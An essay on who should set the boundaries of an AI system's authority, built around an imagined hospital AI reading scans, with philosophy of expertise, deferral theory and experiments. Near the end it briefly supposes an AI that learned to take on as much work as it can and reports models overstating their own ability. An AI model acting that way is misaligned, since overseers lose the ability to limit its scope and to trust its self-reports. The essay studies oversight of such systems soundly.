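# Who Decides the Boundaries of an AI System's Competence-Based Authority

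## Authority that rests on competence, and what setting its limits involves

Competence-based authority is a claim to deference that rests on having better judgment than the person who defers. A pharmacist has it over most customers about drug interactions, but not about mortgages. AI systems now have such a claim on some tasks but judge worse than their users on others, sometimes very similar ones. Someone therefore has to decide which matters an AI system's authority covers. These boundary decisions fall to an overseer, a person or body responsible for supervising the system and able to limit what it may do. An overseer may be less skilled at the task than the system, in which case it is unclear how they could tell where the system's skill ends.

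Suppose a hospital runs an AI system that reads chest X-rays, and several years of hospital records show that the system misses less disease and raises fewer false alarms than the staff do. Doctors act on its readings. The system then generates a proposal that it also read CT scans, with no radiologist reviewing them afterwards. A CT scan is a stack of cross-sections through the body, often hundreds of images, while an X-ray examination has one or two. Should the hospital agree, and who should decide?

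The example is invented, but it is close to a real case. Geekweek's *Ponad 250 szpitali korzysta z AI. Ma pisać opisy badań za lekarzy*, a Polish news report from November 2026, describes an experimental tool from the company Qure.ai that drafts radiology reports from the images. The company is starting with chest X-rays and plans to extend the tool to other kinds of imaging. For now, a radiologist has to check and sign every report.

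### Raz's service conception

The best-known account of how better judgement could give anyone authority is the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's "service conception", which he set out in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) and returned to in *The Problem of Authority* (2006). On this account, an authority earns its standing by serving the people under it, which means helping them do what they already had reason to do.

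The core of the account is the normal justification thesis, under which one party normally has authority over another if the second would better act on the reasons that already apply to her by treating the first party's directives as binding than by working from those reasons herself. A hospital doctor has reason to treat the patients who have pneumonia and not the others, whether or not the hospital has an AI system. If she would treat more of the right patients by acting on the system's readings than by reading the films herself, the system satisfies the thesis with respect to her. The comparison covers a whole range of cases, so the system can still satisfy the thesis even if it misreads a film that she reads correctly.

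Raz adds an independence condition, which requires that following the authority matter more, on the question at hand, than deciding for oneself. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, explains that the condition is meant to protect autonomy, the value of being part author of one's own life. A patient with a slow-growing tumour may have to choose between an operation and watchful waiting. Even if the hospital's system could predict better than he can which choice he would later be glad of, there is a good case that he should make the choice. A boundary based on skill alone would therefore be too wide. The dependence thesis further requires that directives be based on reasons that already apply to the people subject to them. A system tuned to shorten the hospital's queues, even if it missed some disease as a result, would not meet this requirement.

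The next part of the theory, preemption, is the most debated. An authority's directive replaces the reasons it was supposed to take into account, so the subject should not weigh it alongside them. Placani (2021) recounts in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* that Raz borrows the legal idea of a matter already judged, in which the authority has weighed the opposing reasons and its verdict takes their place. The doctor may still look at the film and think the system is wrong, but she may not act on that thought.

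Suppose a system misreads 30 of 1,000 chest films, a doctor working alone misreads 80, and, for simplicity, they never misread the same one. They then disagree on 110 films. If the doctor follows her own view on all of them, she makes the same 80 errors she would have made without the system. If she always follows the system, she makes 30. To make fewer than 30, she must be right more often than wrong on the films where she overrides it, but across all 110 disagreements she is right only 30 times. A doctor who could pick out those 30 films would make fewer errors than either she or the system would alone, but one who overrides the system whenever she feels sure probably would not.

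Preemption also makes the location of the boundary important. On Placani's summary, an authority's directives can displace even weighty reasons of the kinds they cover, but only within the authority's scope. If the hospital sets the boundary too wide, doctors who follow the rules properly will set aside their own sound judgement of a CT scan in favour of a worse one.

The last requirement is that an authority's legitimacy be knowable. Raz's reasoning, which Kirby quotes at length, is that the point of having an authority is to act better by following it, and people can reliably do that only if they have reliable beliefs about who the authority is. Hence his blunt conclusion that "to exist authorities must be knowable". The inquiry need only be as thorough as the importance of the matter warrants. For AI systems the consequence is severe. A system that in fact read CT scans better than any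 radiologist, in a way that nobody could establish, would have no authority over CT scans at all. (Placani doubts that people can often meet this requirement even with human authorities.)

Raz had commands in mind, especially those of states, whereas an AI system's X-ray reading is closer to expert testimony. But Raz justifies deference to experts on the same basis, as Quigley (2023) points out in *Against Deference to Authority*. The system's readings also function as directives once a hospital instructs its doctors to act on them.

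### Authority in pieces

On this view, authority covers only particular subjects and particular people. Raz's example, which Quigley retells, is a pharmacologist living under ordinary drug laws. She knows more than the legislature about which drugs are safe, so its expertise gives her no reason to defer on that subject. Her neighbours, who lack her knowledge, should still defer on drugs. On building codes or food hygiene, she is as ignorant as they are and should defer too.

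Radiology provides an example of how an AI system's authority can vary by person. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) is a benchmark of 50 difficult diagnostic cases. In *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported that Google's model got 51% of them right, compared with 45% for radiology trainees and 83% for board-certified radiologists. If those were the only cases that mattered, the trainees would have had reason to follow the model and the certified radiologists would not, so the model would have had authority only for the trainees. This pattern is expected under the normal justification thesis, although the cases are deliberately hard and the figures are little guide to performance on a normal day's films.

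Quigley thinks the domains of authority can be smaller than Raz allowed. A person with no general expertise may happen to know something decisive about a single case, which he calls accidental expertise. In the hospital, this might be a nurse who could not read X-rays for a living but knows that a patient had part of a lung removed years ago, when the system has read the gap as a collapse. If such cases can turn up anywhere, nobody can specify in advance exactly where people do better by deferring. And if people have to work out case by case whether they are inside the domain, they are doing the deliberation that preemption was supposed to spare them. Quigley would therefore replace preemption with a habit of obedience that people interrupt when they see certain warning signs. Whether or not that rescues the theory, a sensible hospital would do something similar by following the system routinely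 and training staff to recognise when they should stop.

### A boundary that is irregular and moves

Human skill is uneven too. The certified radiologists in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* scored 98% on the MRI cases and 79% on the CT cases. But hospitals have long experience with how human skill varies, and training and certificates track it fairly well. A hospital can expect someone who reads difficult chest films accurately to manage the easy ones.

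That inference is much weaker for AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes their capabilities as "jagged", meaning that they vary widely among tasks and contexts. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) adds that small changes in phrasing or formatting can flip performance in ways that are hard to predict. It also cites a field experiment with management consultants in which AI improved work on some realistic tasks and damaged it on others that looked similar. Its main point is that a system can be very good on average and still be hard to use well if its users cannot tell which cases it is bad at.

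The best recent evidence concerns the step the imaginary hospital is considering. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) audited 10 models that write chest X-ray reports and 13 that write CT reports, across seven public datasets. Its method breaks each AI-written report into separate findings, matches them with those in a reference report, and counts the clinically significant errors, meaning mistakes serious enough to affect the patient's care or follow-up. A language model does most of the matching and grading. Radiologists checked a sample and confirmed 93.6% of the errors the model had counted in it.

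One comparison was with a template, a stock report that describes a normal scan and is written without looking at the images. Several of the chest X-ray models made fewer significant errors than the template, but most of the CT models made more. The template's errors are nearly all omissions because it reports no disease. A model does better than the template by adding real findings and worse by adding unsupported ones, and most of the CT models added more unsupported findings than correct ones. By this measure, a hospital that chose one of these CT models because of good X-ray results would have done better using the template.

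The audit is good evidence that skill at chest X-rays is a poor guide to skill at CT, but it has limits. Beating a template falls far short of beating a radiologist, so the audit does not show that any of the X-ray models deserves deference. It also compares groups of models rather than following a single system from X-rays to CT. And the scoring treats the radiologist's report as correct and anything it doesn't mention as absent, so a model would lose marks for spotting a real nodule that the radiologist had missed.

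An AI system can also be competent at only part of what looks like a single task. *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning* (2026) tested whether AI models could judge if two scans were properly aligned, using two presentations that a radiologist would hardly think of as requiring different skills. Even fairly old models such as GPT-5.2 did well when the two images were blended into one, but only the newest models managed when the images came with contours instead.

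The limits of an AI system's competence also change quickly. When *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* came out in September 2025, the best model got about 30% of the cases right; by November the best figure was 51%. The benchmark's second version has 200 cases and a scoring rule that penalises confident mistakes. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that radiologists scored 988.7 points out of 2,000, while the top-scoring of 16 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy of the models, close to that of the radiologists, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at recognising which cases to hand to a human. Which model is best therefore depends on what one wants from it. Any boundary the hospital draws holds for one version of one system, and the next update may make it too wide in one place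 and too narrow in another.

### Where the line is, who speaks first, who speaks last

People who argue about the limits of an AI system's authority are often arguing about different things. One is the factual question of which cases the system judges better than the people who would defer to it. Another is who has the first say, meaning the power to make the initial ruling on the boundary. A third is who has the last word, meaning the power to make the final ruling.

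What the hospital permits the system to do can easily differ from what the system is competent to do. Suppose the system reads chest CTs better than the radiologists and abdominal CTs worse. Under the hospital's rules, the head of radiology decides first, but a safety committee of two doctors, a nurse manager, a lawyer and a patients' representative makes the final decision. The head of radiology rejects the whole proposal. The committee, impressed by the system's X-ray record, overrules her and approves all of it. She is wrong about chest CTs and the committee is wrong about abdominal CTs, but the committee's decision takes effect the next morning. The system then has official permission to read abdominal scans but, by Raz's test, no legitimate authority over them. Had the committee backed the head of radiology, no doctor could have relied on the system for chest CTs, even though it reads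 them better than the radiologists.

The hospital could also let the system make the initial decision about which scans it can read and which should go to a radiologist. The system's assessment of its own weak spots may well be the best informed, which is a reason to consider it first. But that does not settle who should decide when somebody objects. Even if there are good reasons to give people the final decision, they may still set the wrong limits.

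A 2026 dispute over New York's public hospitals shows that whether an AI is competent and who may authorize its use are separate questions. Mitchell Katz, who runs the hospitals, said that they could replace "a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if they were ready to take on the regulatory challenge. According to Futurism's *America's Largest Hospital System Ready to Start Replacing Radiologists With AI*, he had in mind, among other things, breast cancer screening in which a radiologist sees only the images that the AI has flagged as abnormal. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, replied that letting AI read scans alone would immediately harm and kill patients. The two men disagree about whether the AI can do the work safely, but neither thinks that the hospitals' opinion of the software is enough to permit its use without the regulators' approval.

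### Two meanings of competence

Katz claimed that the software has one kind of competence and conceded that it lacks another. In everyday English, competence means skill. In law it also means power: a court is competent to hear a case if the case falls within its jurisdiction, the range of matters it has the legal power to decide. A radiologist who loses her licence keeps her skill but loses her legal competence, while a judge who has never understood a patent may still be legally competent to rule on one. German lawyers use *Kompetenz* for legal power, and their term *Kompetenz-Kompetenz* refers to a body's power to rule on the extent of its own jurisdiction, not to its skill.

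The comparison is still useful because courts, arbitrators and agencies have long helped to decide how far their own powers reach. Lawyers have thought hard about who should rule first on such a question, who should rule last, and how wrong the first ruling must be before anyone overturns it. These ways of dividing up decisions don't depend on the subject being decided, so a hospital can use them for decisions about CT scans.

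It is dangerous to confuse the right to decide with competence at a task. If a country's highest court wrongly rules that it has jurisdiction, the parties are generally still bound, because a final ruling can create the power it asserts. A ruling can't create skill, so if the hospital's system or its safety committee wrongly declares that the system can read abdominal scans, the system will go on misreading them. It is just as easy to infer that a system is entitled to decide because it is better at a task, but many philosophers reject that inference. The legal comparison also hides a difference between the reviewers. A court that checks an arbitrator's jurisdiction can read the same contract as the arbitrator, with much the same training, whereas most members of the hospital's committee couldn't interpret the CT scan the system read.

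## Why judging competence seems to require competence

Most members of the imaginary hospital's safety committee can't read a CT scan, yet they have to decide whether the AI system can. People have long suspected that non-experts can't make such decisions well. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates argues that only a doctor can tell a real doctor from a pretender.

### The doctor and the pretender

Critias, answering Socrates' questions, has defined temperance as a "science of science", or knowledge of knowledge and of its absence. They agree that this would be an enormous benefit if it told people what they and others knew. Rulers who had it would leave whatever they didn't understand to people who did, so households and cities would run without error. The committee needs this skill. Its members don't need to read scans if they can tell who, or what, reads them well.

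Socrates grants for the sake of argument that such a science exists, but says that by itself it can only separate knowledge from the lack of it. Medicine differs from other kinds of knowledge because it concerns health and disease, and people learn about health through medicine, just as they learn about harmony through music. Someone with only the science of science could therefore tell that a man knew something, but not what he knew. To find out whether he was a doctor, an examiner would have to test him on health and disease, checking whether what he said about actual cases was true and what he did was right.

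Socrates then asks whether anyone could pursue either question without the medical art, and Critias says no, so the examiner would have to be a doctor too. Craftsmen can recognise others in their own craft, but the error-free city is no longer possible, because its rulers would have to master every job they delegated. Socrates allows that the science of science might help someone who has also learned a subject to test other people in it. On this view, a radiologist with a good grasp of evidence would make a better examiner than one without, but a statistician who knew no radiology couldn't examine the system at all.

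Critias concedes too easily. Socrates conflates what a doctor says with what a doctor does, and a patient's family can often see for themselves whether a treatment worked. Still, the hospital's problem is harder than Plato's in one respect. A mediocre doctor could presumably expose a quack, whereas the hospital may have to judge a system better than any doctor it could ask.

### The regress

With that difference built in, the argument becomes a regress, in which each answer raises the same question again:

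1. An overseer should extend an AI system's authority to a matter only if she has good reason to believe that the system judges it better than the people who would defer.
2. She can get such a reason only by assessing the system's judgements herself or by relying on another judge who has assessed them.
3. Nobody can assess judgements on a matter without being at least as competent at it as whoever made them.
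4. The overseer is less competent at the matter than the system.
5. Relying on another judge gives her a good reason only if she has good reason to believe that the judge is competent to assess the system.

By premises 3 and 4, the overseer can't assess the system herself, so she needs another judge. That judge must be at least as competent as the system, and therefore more competent than she is. She can't assess the judge either, so she needs somebody else to vouch for him.

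This can end in three ways. One is an endless chain of judges, in which the committee relies on the head of radiology, who relies on a professional college, which relies on the researchers who ran its trials, and so on until time or money runs out. If the system reads CT scans better than every radiologist, no human qualifies as even the first judge.

The committee could also reason in a circle, by asking the system whether it can read CT scans, or by asking a second AI system whose only qualification is that it usually agrees with the first. Either way, the committee is relying on the system's own judgment to establish its competence, and a bad system could endorse itself just as well as a good one.

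Finally, the committee can stop at something it accepts without consulting another judge. It then has to justify stopping there, because without a justification, its choice would be no better than accepting the sales brochure. The justification could be evidence that people outside the field can assess, or a right to decide that doesn't come from skill, such as the political standing of the people affected.

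### Goldman's five sources of evidence

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman makes the best-known attempt to find evidence that outsiders can assess. He credits the *Charmides* with posing the problem and asks how a novice can choose between two rival experts while remaining a novice. He considers five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by "meta-experts" (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, replies that a novice lacks the expertise to use any of these properly. If the hospital's system reports a tumour on an abdominal CT and a radiologist says there isn't one, then by Levy's argument a novice can't reliably use Goldman's sources to decide which to believe.

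**Arguments.** A novice can seldom judge an expert's premises, or how well they support the conclusion. Goldman thinks she may still learn something from the debate if one side answers every objection and the other cannot. He trusts speed and polish less, because skilled debaters can have both without knowing much. Levy expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts unless the experts are skilled debaters too. AI makes the problem worse because a language model can write a fluent defence of a wrong reading. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that showing users a model's step-by-step reasoning encourages them to see it as a superior thinker and defer to it. An argument is still useful when it points the novice to something she can check, such as an old report that records the same lump at the same size.

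Goldman uses simple probability theory to show that a second opinion may add nothing to the first. Suppose an AI system reports a tumour in 90% of patients who have one and 10% of those who don't. Its report then multiplies the odds of a tumour by nine. If a second model agrees, the effect on the odds depends on how often that model agrees with correct reports of a tumour compared with mistaken ones. If it agrees with 80% of both, its agreement adds nothing. If it agrees with 80% of correct reports but only 20% of mistaken ones, its agreement multiplies the odds by another four, so the two reports together multiply them by 36.

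Goldman uses the term "non-discriminating reflector" for an adviser who would agree with another whether or not the other is right. Two CT models trained on the same scans and the same radiologists' labels could come close to this, and a committee would struggle to detect it. Levy raises the same problem for human experts, since judging how much they should rely on each other requires knowledge of their field. Radiologists' agreement with a system is more independent than a sister model's, but it can't show that the system is better than they are. A system that surpasses all of them must sometimes be right when they are unanimously wrong, and on those scans their consensus counts against it.

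Goldman treats **credentials** as another form of agreement, because certifiers pass trainees who have mastered the methods and facts that the certifiers themselves accept. Radiologists can certify that a system reads scans about as well as they do, but if they also write the answer key, it will be marked wrong wherever it correctly sees something they missed. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that critical review of AI agents by human peers could become obsolete. They want trust to rest partly on "demonstrable competence", but people who can no longer review the agents may also be unable to follow the demonstration.

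The committee can take into account the interests of the people advising it. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The committee can learn, without knowing any radiology, that the vendor earns more if the system reads more scans, or that the radiologists may lose work. This evidence stays available however good the AI gets. But it only helps the committee decide how far to discount what people tell it, and here both sides have something to gain.

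Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. His example is a statement that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. People today need astronomy to tell whether it is true, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe can check by looking up. Someone who repeatedly gets such statements right must know something that others don't. Similarly, if a system predicts which patients will die within a year, an untrained clerk can record whether they did. Of Goldman's five sources of evidence, only track records could show that a system is better than every human expert, because they compare its predictions with what actually happened.

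Levy objects that outcomes are often harder to interpret than they look. New brake pads that work well show that a mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. Likewise, a patient who is healthy five years after an operation on a tumour the system found might have been healthy without it. Levy says that settling the question about the mechanics would require assigning a large number of drivers to them at random, which most people can't do. A health service, though, could randomly assign patients to have their scans read with or without the system and then compare deaths and unnecessary operations. That would take years, and the hospital would probably have updated the system by the end.

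A track record also covers only the kinds of case that went into it. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) points out that a source can be reliable on average and still fail to recognise the limits of its reliability in a particular case. The committee's boundary decision is about CT, and the system's years of chest X-rays provide very little evidence for that decision. The committee would have to collect a new record on CT before it could rely on one.

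Levy concludes more broadly that people can use the five criteria only to extend trust they already have. The committee trusts the hospital's pathologists, so it comes to trust a system when they confirm the tumours it finds. This seems right as a description, and it means that Goldman hasn't refuted a thoroughgoing sceptic. But the committee doesn't need that refutation if it already has good reason to trust its pathologists.

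### Cognitive islands

How much an outsider can learn from results varies by subject. Nguyen (2020), in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a domain "obvious" if ordinary adults can see whether its experts succeed, and "subtle" if they can't. Anyone can test an axe-thrower with an axe and a target. Most people can't check an aeronautical engineer's calculations, but they can see that planes rarely fall down, which gives them a reason to trust the profession and therefore its licences. A subtle domain may also be linked to an obvious one. Nguyen can't judge particle physics himself, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and their reactors work. He calls a subtle domain without such a link a "cognitive island", and suggests morality and aesthetics as likely examples.

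Radiology isn't an island, because surgeons who operate on the basis of a CT scan find out whether the appendix has burst, and people who know no surgery can see that patients go home well. But parts of radiology are closer to what Nguyen calls a "cognitive swamp", where tests exist but are so difficult or obscure that for a time the domain works much like an island. His example is high finance before the mortgage crash. Diagnosing slow-growing tumours might be another, because it can take many years to learn whether a scan was read correctly, and treatment may destroy the evidence.

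Nguyen also argues that experts can be useful on an island. Complete novices can't identify them, but people with some skill can recognise others who have more. One of his cases is a student whose academic adviser keeps challenging his views with new arguments. The student couldn't have produced the arguments himself, but once he has heard them he can usually see that they are better than his own. A radiologist could learn to respect an AI system in the same way if it repeatedly pointed out faint abnormalities that she had missed but could see once she knew where to look. This is a direct counterexample to premise 3, but it doesn't extend to systems that rely on patterns no human eye can pick out, because the radiologist couldn't see those even after they were pointed out.

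This method also works only if the judge's own skill is roughly sound. People whose judgement is badly off will pick advisers who share their errors, then grow more confident when those advisers agree with them. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and stresses that careful and honest people can fall into one. In mainland fields, a failed repair or a crashed plane may eventually correct them, but island fields offer no such correction. People with very different moral outlooks also cannot agree on a public licence for moral experts. An AI system's advice on whether a dying patient should have another operation would be partly moral. A committee that approved the system because its advice sounded wise might only have found one that shared the committee's prejudices.

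### Three doubts about knowing who has authority

Raz requires that people be able to know whether an authority is legitimate. Placani gives three reasons to doubt that they can, and these reasons apply to AI to very different degrees.

She begins with a distinction, also drawn by Raz, between believing something and accepting it, which means acting on the assumption that it is true. She argues that if people do better by treating someone's directives as binding, this gives them a reason to act as if that person were a legitimate authority, but not a reason to believe that he is one. The distinction matters little to a hospital, which mainly needs to know whether its doctors should act on the system's readings. Her argument is also doubtful as an objection to Raz. On his account, being a legitimate authority normally consists in meeting the conditions, so evidence that a system meets them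 is evidence that it is legitimate.

Placani also points to a problem with Raz's independence condition, which is met only when better decisions matter more than deciding for oneself. Raz concedes that these values sometimes can't be compared, and it would then be undetermined whether people are subject to the authority at all. This is a serious difficulty for the patient with the slow-growing tumour, and more data about the system's accuracy wouldn't resolve it. It hardly matters when a doctor wants to know if a shadow is pneumonia, since nobody's autonomy depends on working that out unaided.

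The remaining doubt is that Raz never fully explains what he calls "right reason", so people may be unable to tell whether an authority has brought them closer to it. In radiology, whether a bone is broken is clear enough, but it is less clear whether a system helps patients by reporting every tiny nodule, most of which might never harm them. Placani adds, following Margaret Martin, that preemption makes checking harder, because people are supposed to keep assessing whether the authority improves their decisions while setting aside the reasons they would need to assess it. For AI this may be the most practical of her worries, since doctors who always start from the system's reading will have few independent readings to compare with it. A hospital could address this by having them read a random sample of scans before seeing the system's reading.

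### Recognising an authority and deferring to it

Suppose the committee establishes that the system reads chest CTs better than the radiologists. The committee still has to decide how much weight a radiologist should give to the system's reading when she disagrees with it. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) separates the question of how to identify an authority from how to treat its views once people have recognised it, and addresses only the second.

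One answer is preemption, but Lange thinks the usual objections to it are stronger for AI. Users may assume that such a successful system has already considered whatever they know. They may also fail to notice when it goes wrong, because it shows no hesitation or self-doubt, and if it gives no reasons, a doctor who discards her own is left with none. He prefers a "total evidence" view, on which the output is a weighty reason that the user combines with others. In practice his rule is to defer by default, but to withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

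- The question falls outside the system's validated domain.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

The last of these needs little expertise, because the nurse who knew about a patient's old lung operation could raise it without being able to read the scan. The others assume that someone has already validated the domain and that someone knows which other authorities are comparably reliable. Lange's rule can therefore guide the radiologist looking at a scan, but it doesn't help the committee decide where to draw the boundary. He thinks few current AI systems would qualify as authorities, though narrow medical imaging tools come close if they have been through rigorous clinical validation.

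The committee can also get one decision right and the other wrong. It might be right that the system is better on average but wrong to forbid radiologists from ever overriding it. Or it might adopt a sensible rule for overriding a system that should never have been reading CT scans.

### Which premise is weakest

Some philosophers would reject premise 5. Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, whom Goldman discusses, hold that a person may accept what others say by default, without special evidence that they are reliable. But as Goldman points out, this doesn't help when two experts contradict each other. If the vendor says that the system can read abdominal CTs and the head of radiology says that it can't, the committee can't accept both. Premise 1 can be challenged too, because a hospital might let a system decide for reasons other than competence, such as a shortage of radiologists. But then the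 system's authority wouldn't be competence-based.

Premise 3 is the weakest. Goldman's eclipse example shows that people with no skill in a subject can sometimes assess judgements about it, and Nguyen's student example shows that people with a little skill can sometimes recognise more. Some answers are also far easier to check than to find. But judging competence still takes competence at some method of checking. Comparing death rates fairly, for example, requires noticing whether the system was given healthier patients. Tests also need careful design, because a forecaster who knows nothing can be nearly sure of passing some kinds. The committee may need a statistician for this, and a reason to trust her, so part of the regress remains. However, she doesn't have to read CT scans better than the system does, and other statisticians can check her work.

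Premise 3 remains plausible where no such check is available, either because the question is largely about values or because the answer comes too late. If the system classifies a slow-growing tumour as harmless, it could take 15 years to find out whether that was right, but the hospital has to decide now whether a radiologist should also look at the scan.

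## Letting the AI decide where it is competent

A hospital that can't tell which CT scans its AI system reads well could let the system do the sorting. The system would report on the scans it was likely to get right and send the others to a radiologist. Computer scientists call passing a case to another decision-maker "deferral". How well deferral works depends on how well the system can predict its own errors, which varies a good deal with the kind of system and the kind of task.

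### The deferral rule

Under the basic rule, the system decides a case when its estimated chance of being right exceeds a threshold, and otherwise passes it on. A classic version is Chow's rule (1970). Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and passing the case on carries a penalty of *c*. A system with probability *p* of being right faces an expected penalty of 1 − *p* if it answers, so it should answer only when *p* is greater than 1 − *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of *c* = 0.2. The system should then answer whenever it is more than 80% likely to be right, whether the exact figure is 88% or 96%. The estimate therefore needs to be accurate mainly near the threshold.

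Chow's rule assumes that whoever receives the case will get it right, as *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) points out. Radiologists make mistakes too. Suppose the radiologist would read the scan correctly with probability *h*, her time costs *d*, and an error costs *L* whoever makes it. If the system answers, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*L*. If it defers, the expected cost is *d* + (1 − *h*)*L*. The system should answer when the first is smaller, which works out as

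*p* > *h* − *d*/*L*.

If the radiologist reads 95% of such scans correctly and an error costs 100 times as much as her reading, the threshold is 94%. If radiologists are so scarce that each reading costs a tenth as much as an error, the threshold falls to 85%.

The hospital can measure *h* and *d* fairly directly. *L* is partly a value judgement, because somebody has to decide how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to send a healthy patient for a biopsy. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) lets the costs of the system's and the expert's decisions vary from case to case. That would allow for a radiologist who is excellent on kidneys and average on lungs, but the hospital would have to specify more costs.

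Estimating *p* requires data. An image classifier attaches a score to each answer, but a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being right only if the classifier is well calibrated. Checking calibration and measuring *h* both take cases with known answers. For abdominal CT, these might be scans followed by surgery, a biopsy or long observation. A hospital with plenty of these cases could also test the system as a whole. Deferral draws a finer boundary, scan by scan, but the hospital still has to collect the evidence.

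### When the AI delegates and when people do

*Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022) compared an AI that chose which images to pass to people with people who chose which images to pass to the AI. The first study had 449 participants from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They all classified the same 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, choosing from ten labels for each photograph and earning five cents per correct answer. The AI was GoogLeNet Inception v3, an image classifier whose score for its best label can be used to estimate its chance of being right.

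One group of 149 people worked alone. Another 154 could press a button to hand any image to the AI, knowing its overall accuracy but not its answers. The remaining 146 also classified every image themselves, and the researchers calculated afterwards what would have happened if the AI had delegated. In this calculation, the AI kept an image if its score was at least 0.717 and otherwise took the person's answer. The researchers chose that threshold because it was the average accuracy of the people working alone, which is equivalent to the rule above if human time is ignored.

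| Arrangement | Images classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Humans alone | 71.7% |
| Humans choose what to delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI chooses what to delegate to humans | 87.0% |
| Ceiling: either the human or the AI is right | 89.9% |

The AI gained ten points by delegating, and a perfect division of the work would have gained about 13. Only three of the 146 pairs did worse than the AI alone, so even quite weak partners helped. Any threshold from 0.65 to 0.81 gave an accuracy above 84%, so the exact choice mattered little. The people who could delegate would have scored higher by handing over every image. Their small advantage over people working alone could easily have been due to chance.

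A second study, with 453 new participants, looked for the reason. Everyone rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. The first group delegated as they liked, the second was advised to delegate any image they rated below 4, and for the third the software delegated those images automatically. Delegation rose from 13% of images in the first group to about 34% in the other two. Accuracy rose only from 74.8% to 76.7% with the advice and 77.5% with automatic delegation, about what the AI achieved alone.

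So people were willing to use the AI, and giving them a good rule didn't help much. Their certainty followed the real difficulty of easy images, but had no detectable relation to difficulty on images that fewer than 70% of people had classified correctly. Fügener and colleagues conclude that people lacked metaknowledge, the ability to judge what they know.

That is probably not the whole explanation. In the first group, people were right on 87% of the images that they kept and rated 4. If people in the third group had been as accurate on the images they kept, and the AI had been right on its usual 77% of the images it received, the combined accuracy would have been about 84%. Either people exaggerated their certainty to keep images for themselves, as the researchers suspect, or the images they handed over were also hard for the AI.

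Two follow-up studies tested how far the results held. In one, people saw the correct answer after every image, along with their own answer and the AI's, but this changed neither their accuracy nor how much they delegated. The other used low-resolution versions of the images. The AI's accuracy fell to 54% and people working alone reached 48%, but a similar calculation put the AI and its human partners together at about 63%. The AI's scores were therefore still useful on worse images than those it was trained on.

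People may also delegate badly because they can't see relevant differences between cases. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy et al., 2025) presents a mathematical model in which a person and a machine each observe only some features of a case. Cases that look alike to the person form a category, and she has to keep or delegate the whole category, even if the machine would do better on half of it. A committee that rules on "abdominal CTs" is in this position. A system that sorts individual scans could make distinctions that the committee can't describe. But two scans that look alike to the system may also differ in something that only the nurse knows about the patient.

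### What the experiment leaves open

People controlled the conditions that made the AI's delegation work. The researchers set the threshold using the human accuracy they had measured. They also had the correct label for every image, so they could check the AI's confidence against its accuracy. Its average confidence score of 0.769 almost exactly matched its accuracy of 77%. A hospital might manage the same check for common findings on CT scans, but it might wait years for the labels for slow-growing tumours.

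The experiment also can't show how well deferral works when the score serves the interests of the AI system or its vendor. GoogLeNet gained nothing by keeping an image instead of deferring. But a vendor that charges per scan earns more when its system defers less, and a more general AI system might have learned in training to take on as much work as it could.

The AI also did not decide whether to take on a new kind of work. People had given it the task, and it only sorted images within it. The distinction matters because an AI can be better at judging individual cases than at judging its skill at a whole task. According to *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025), language models' ratings of their own skill at a described task were comparatively unreliable guides to their performance. Their answers on individual cases were more informative, because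 the models tended to be more accurate where they gave more extreme probabilities. A system might therefore be fairly good at picking which CT scans a radiologist should check but poor at judging whether it should be reading CT scans at all.

### How well language models predict their own success

A language model can state its confidence in words or numbers. Researchers repeatedly compared these statements with results in 2025 and 2026. The stated chances of success are nearly always too high, though they are usually of some use in predicting which tasks will succeed.

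*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing how well a model chooses its own scope. The researchers asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics that studies curved spaces, that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. After they removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's estimates implied that it would settle 61.7% of these, but it settled nine, or 10.3%. It had often mistaken a plausible way of simplifying the problem for a full proof.

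Settling nine open conjectures is remarkable, and it shows that great skill can coexist with poor knowledge of where that skill ends. The estimates were still better than guessing. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher estimate about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Success is also especially hard to predict on unsolved research problems, and mathematicians themselves sometimes spend years on them without success.

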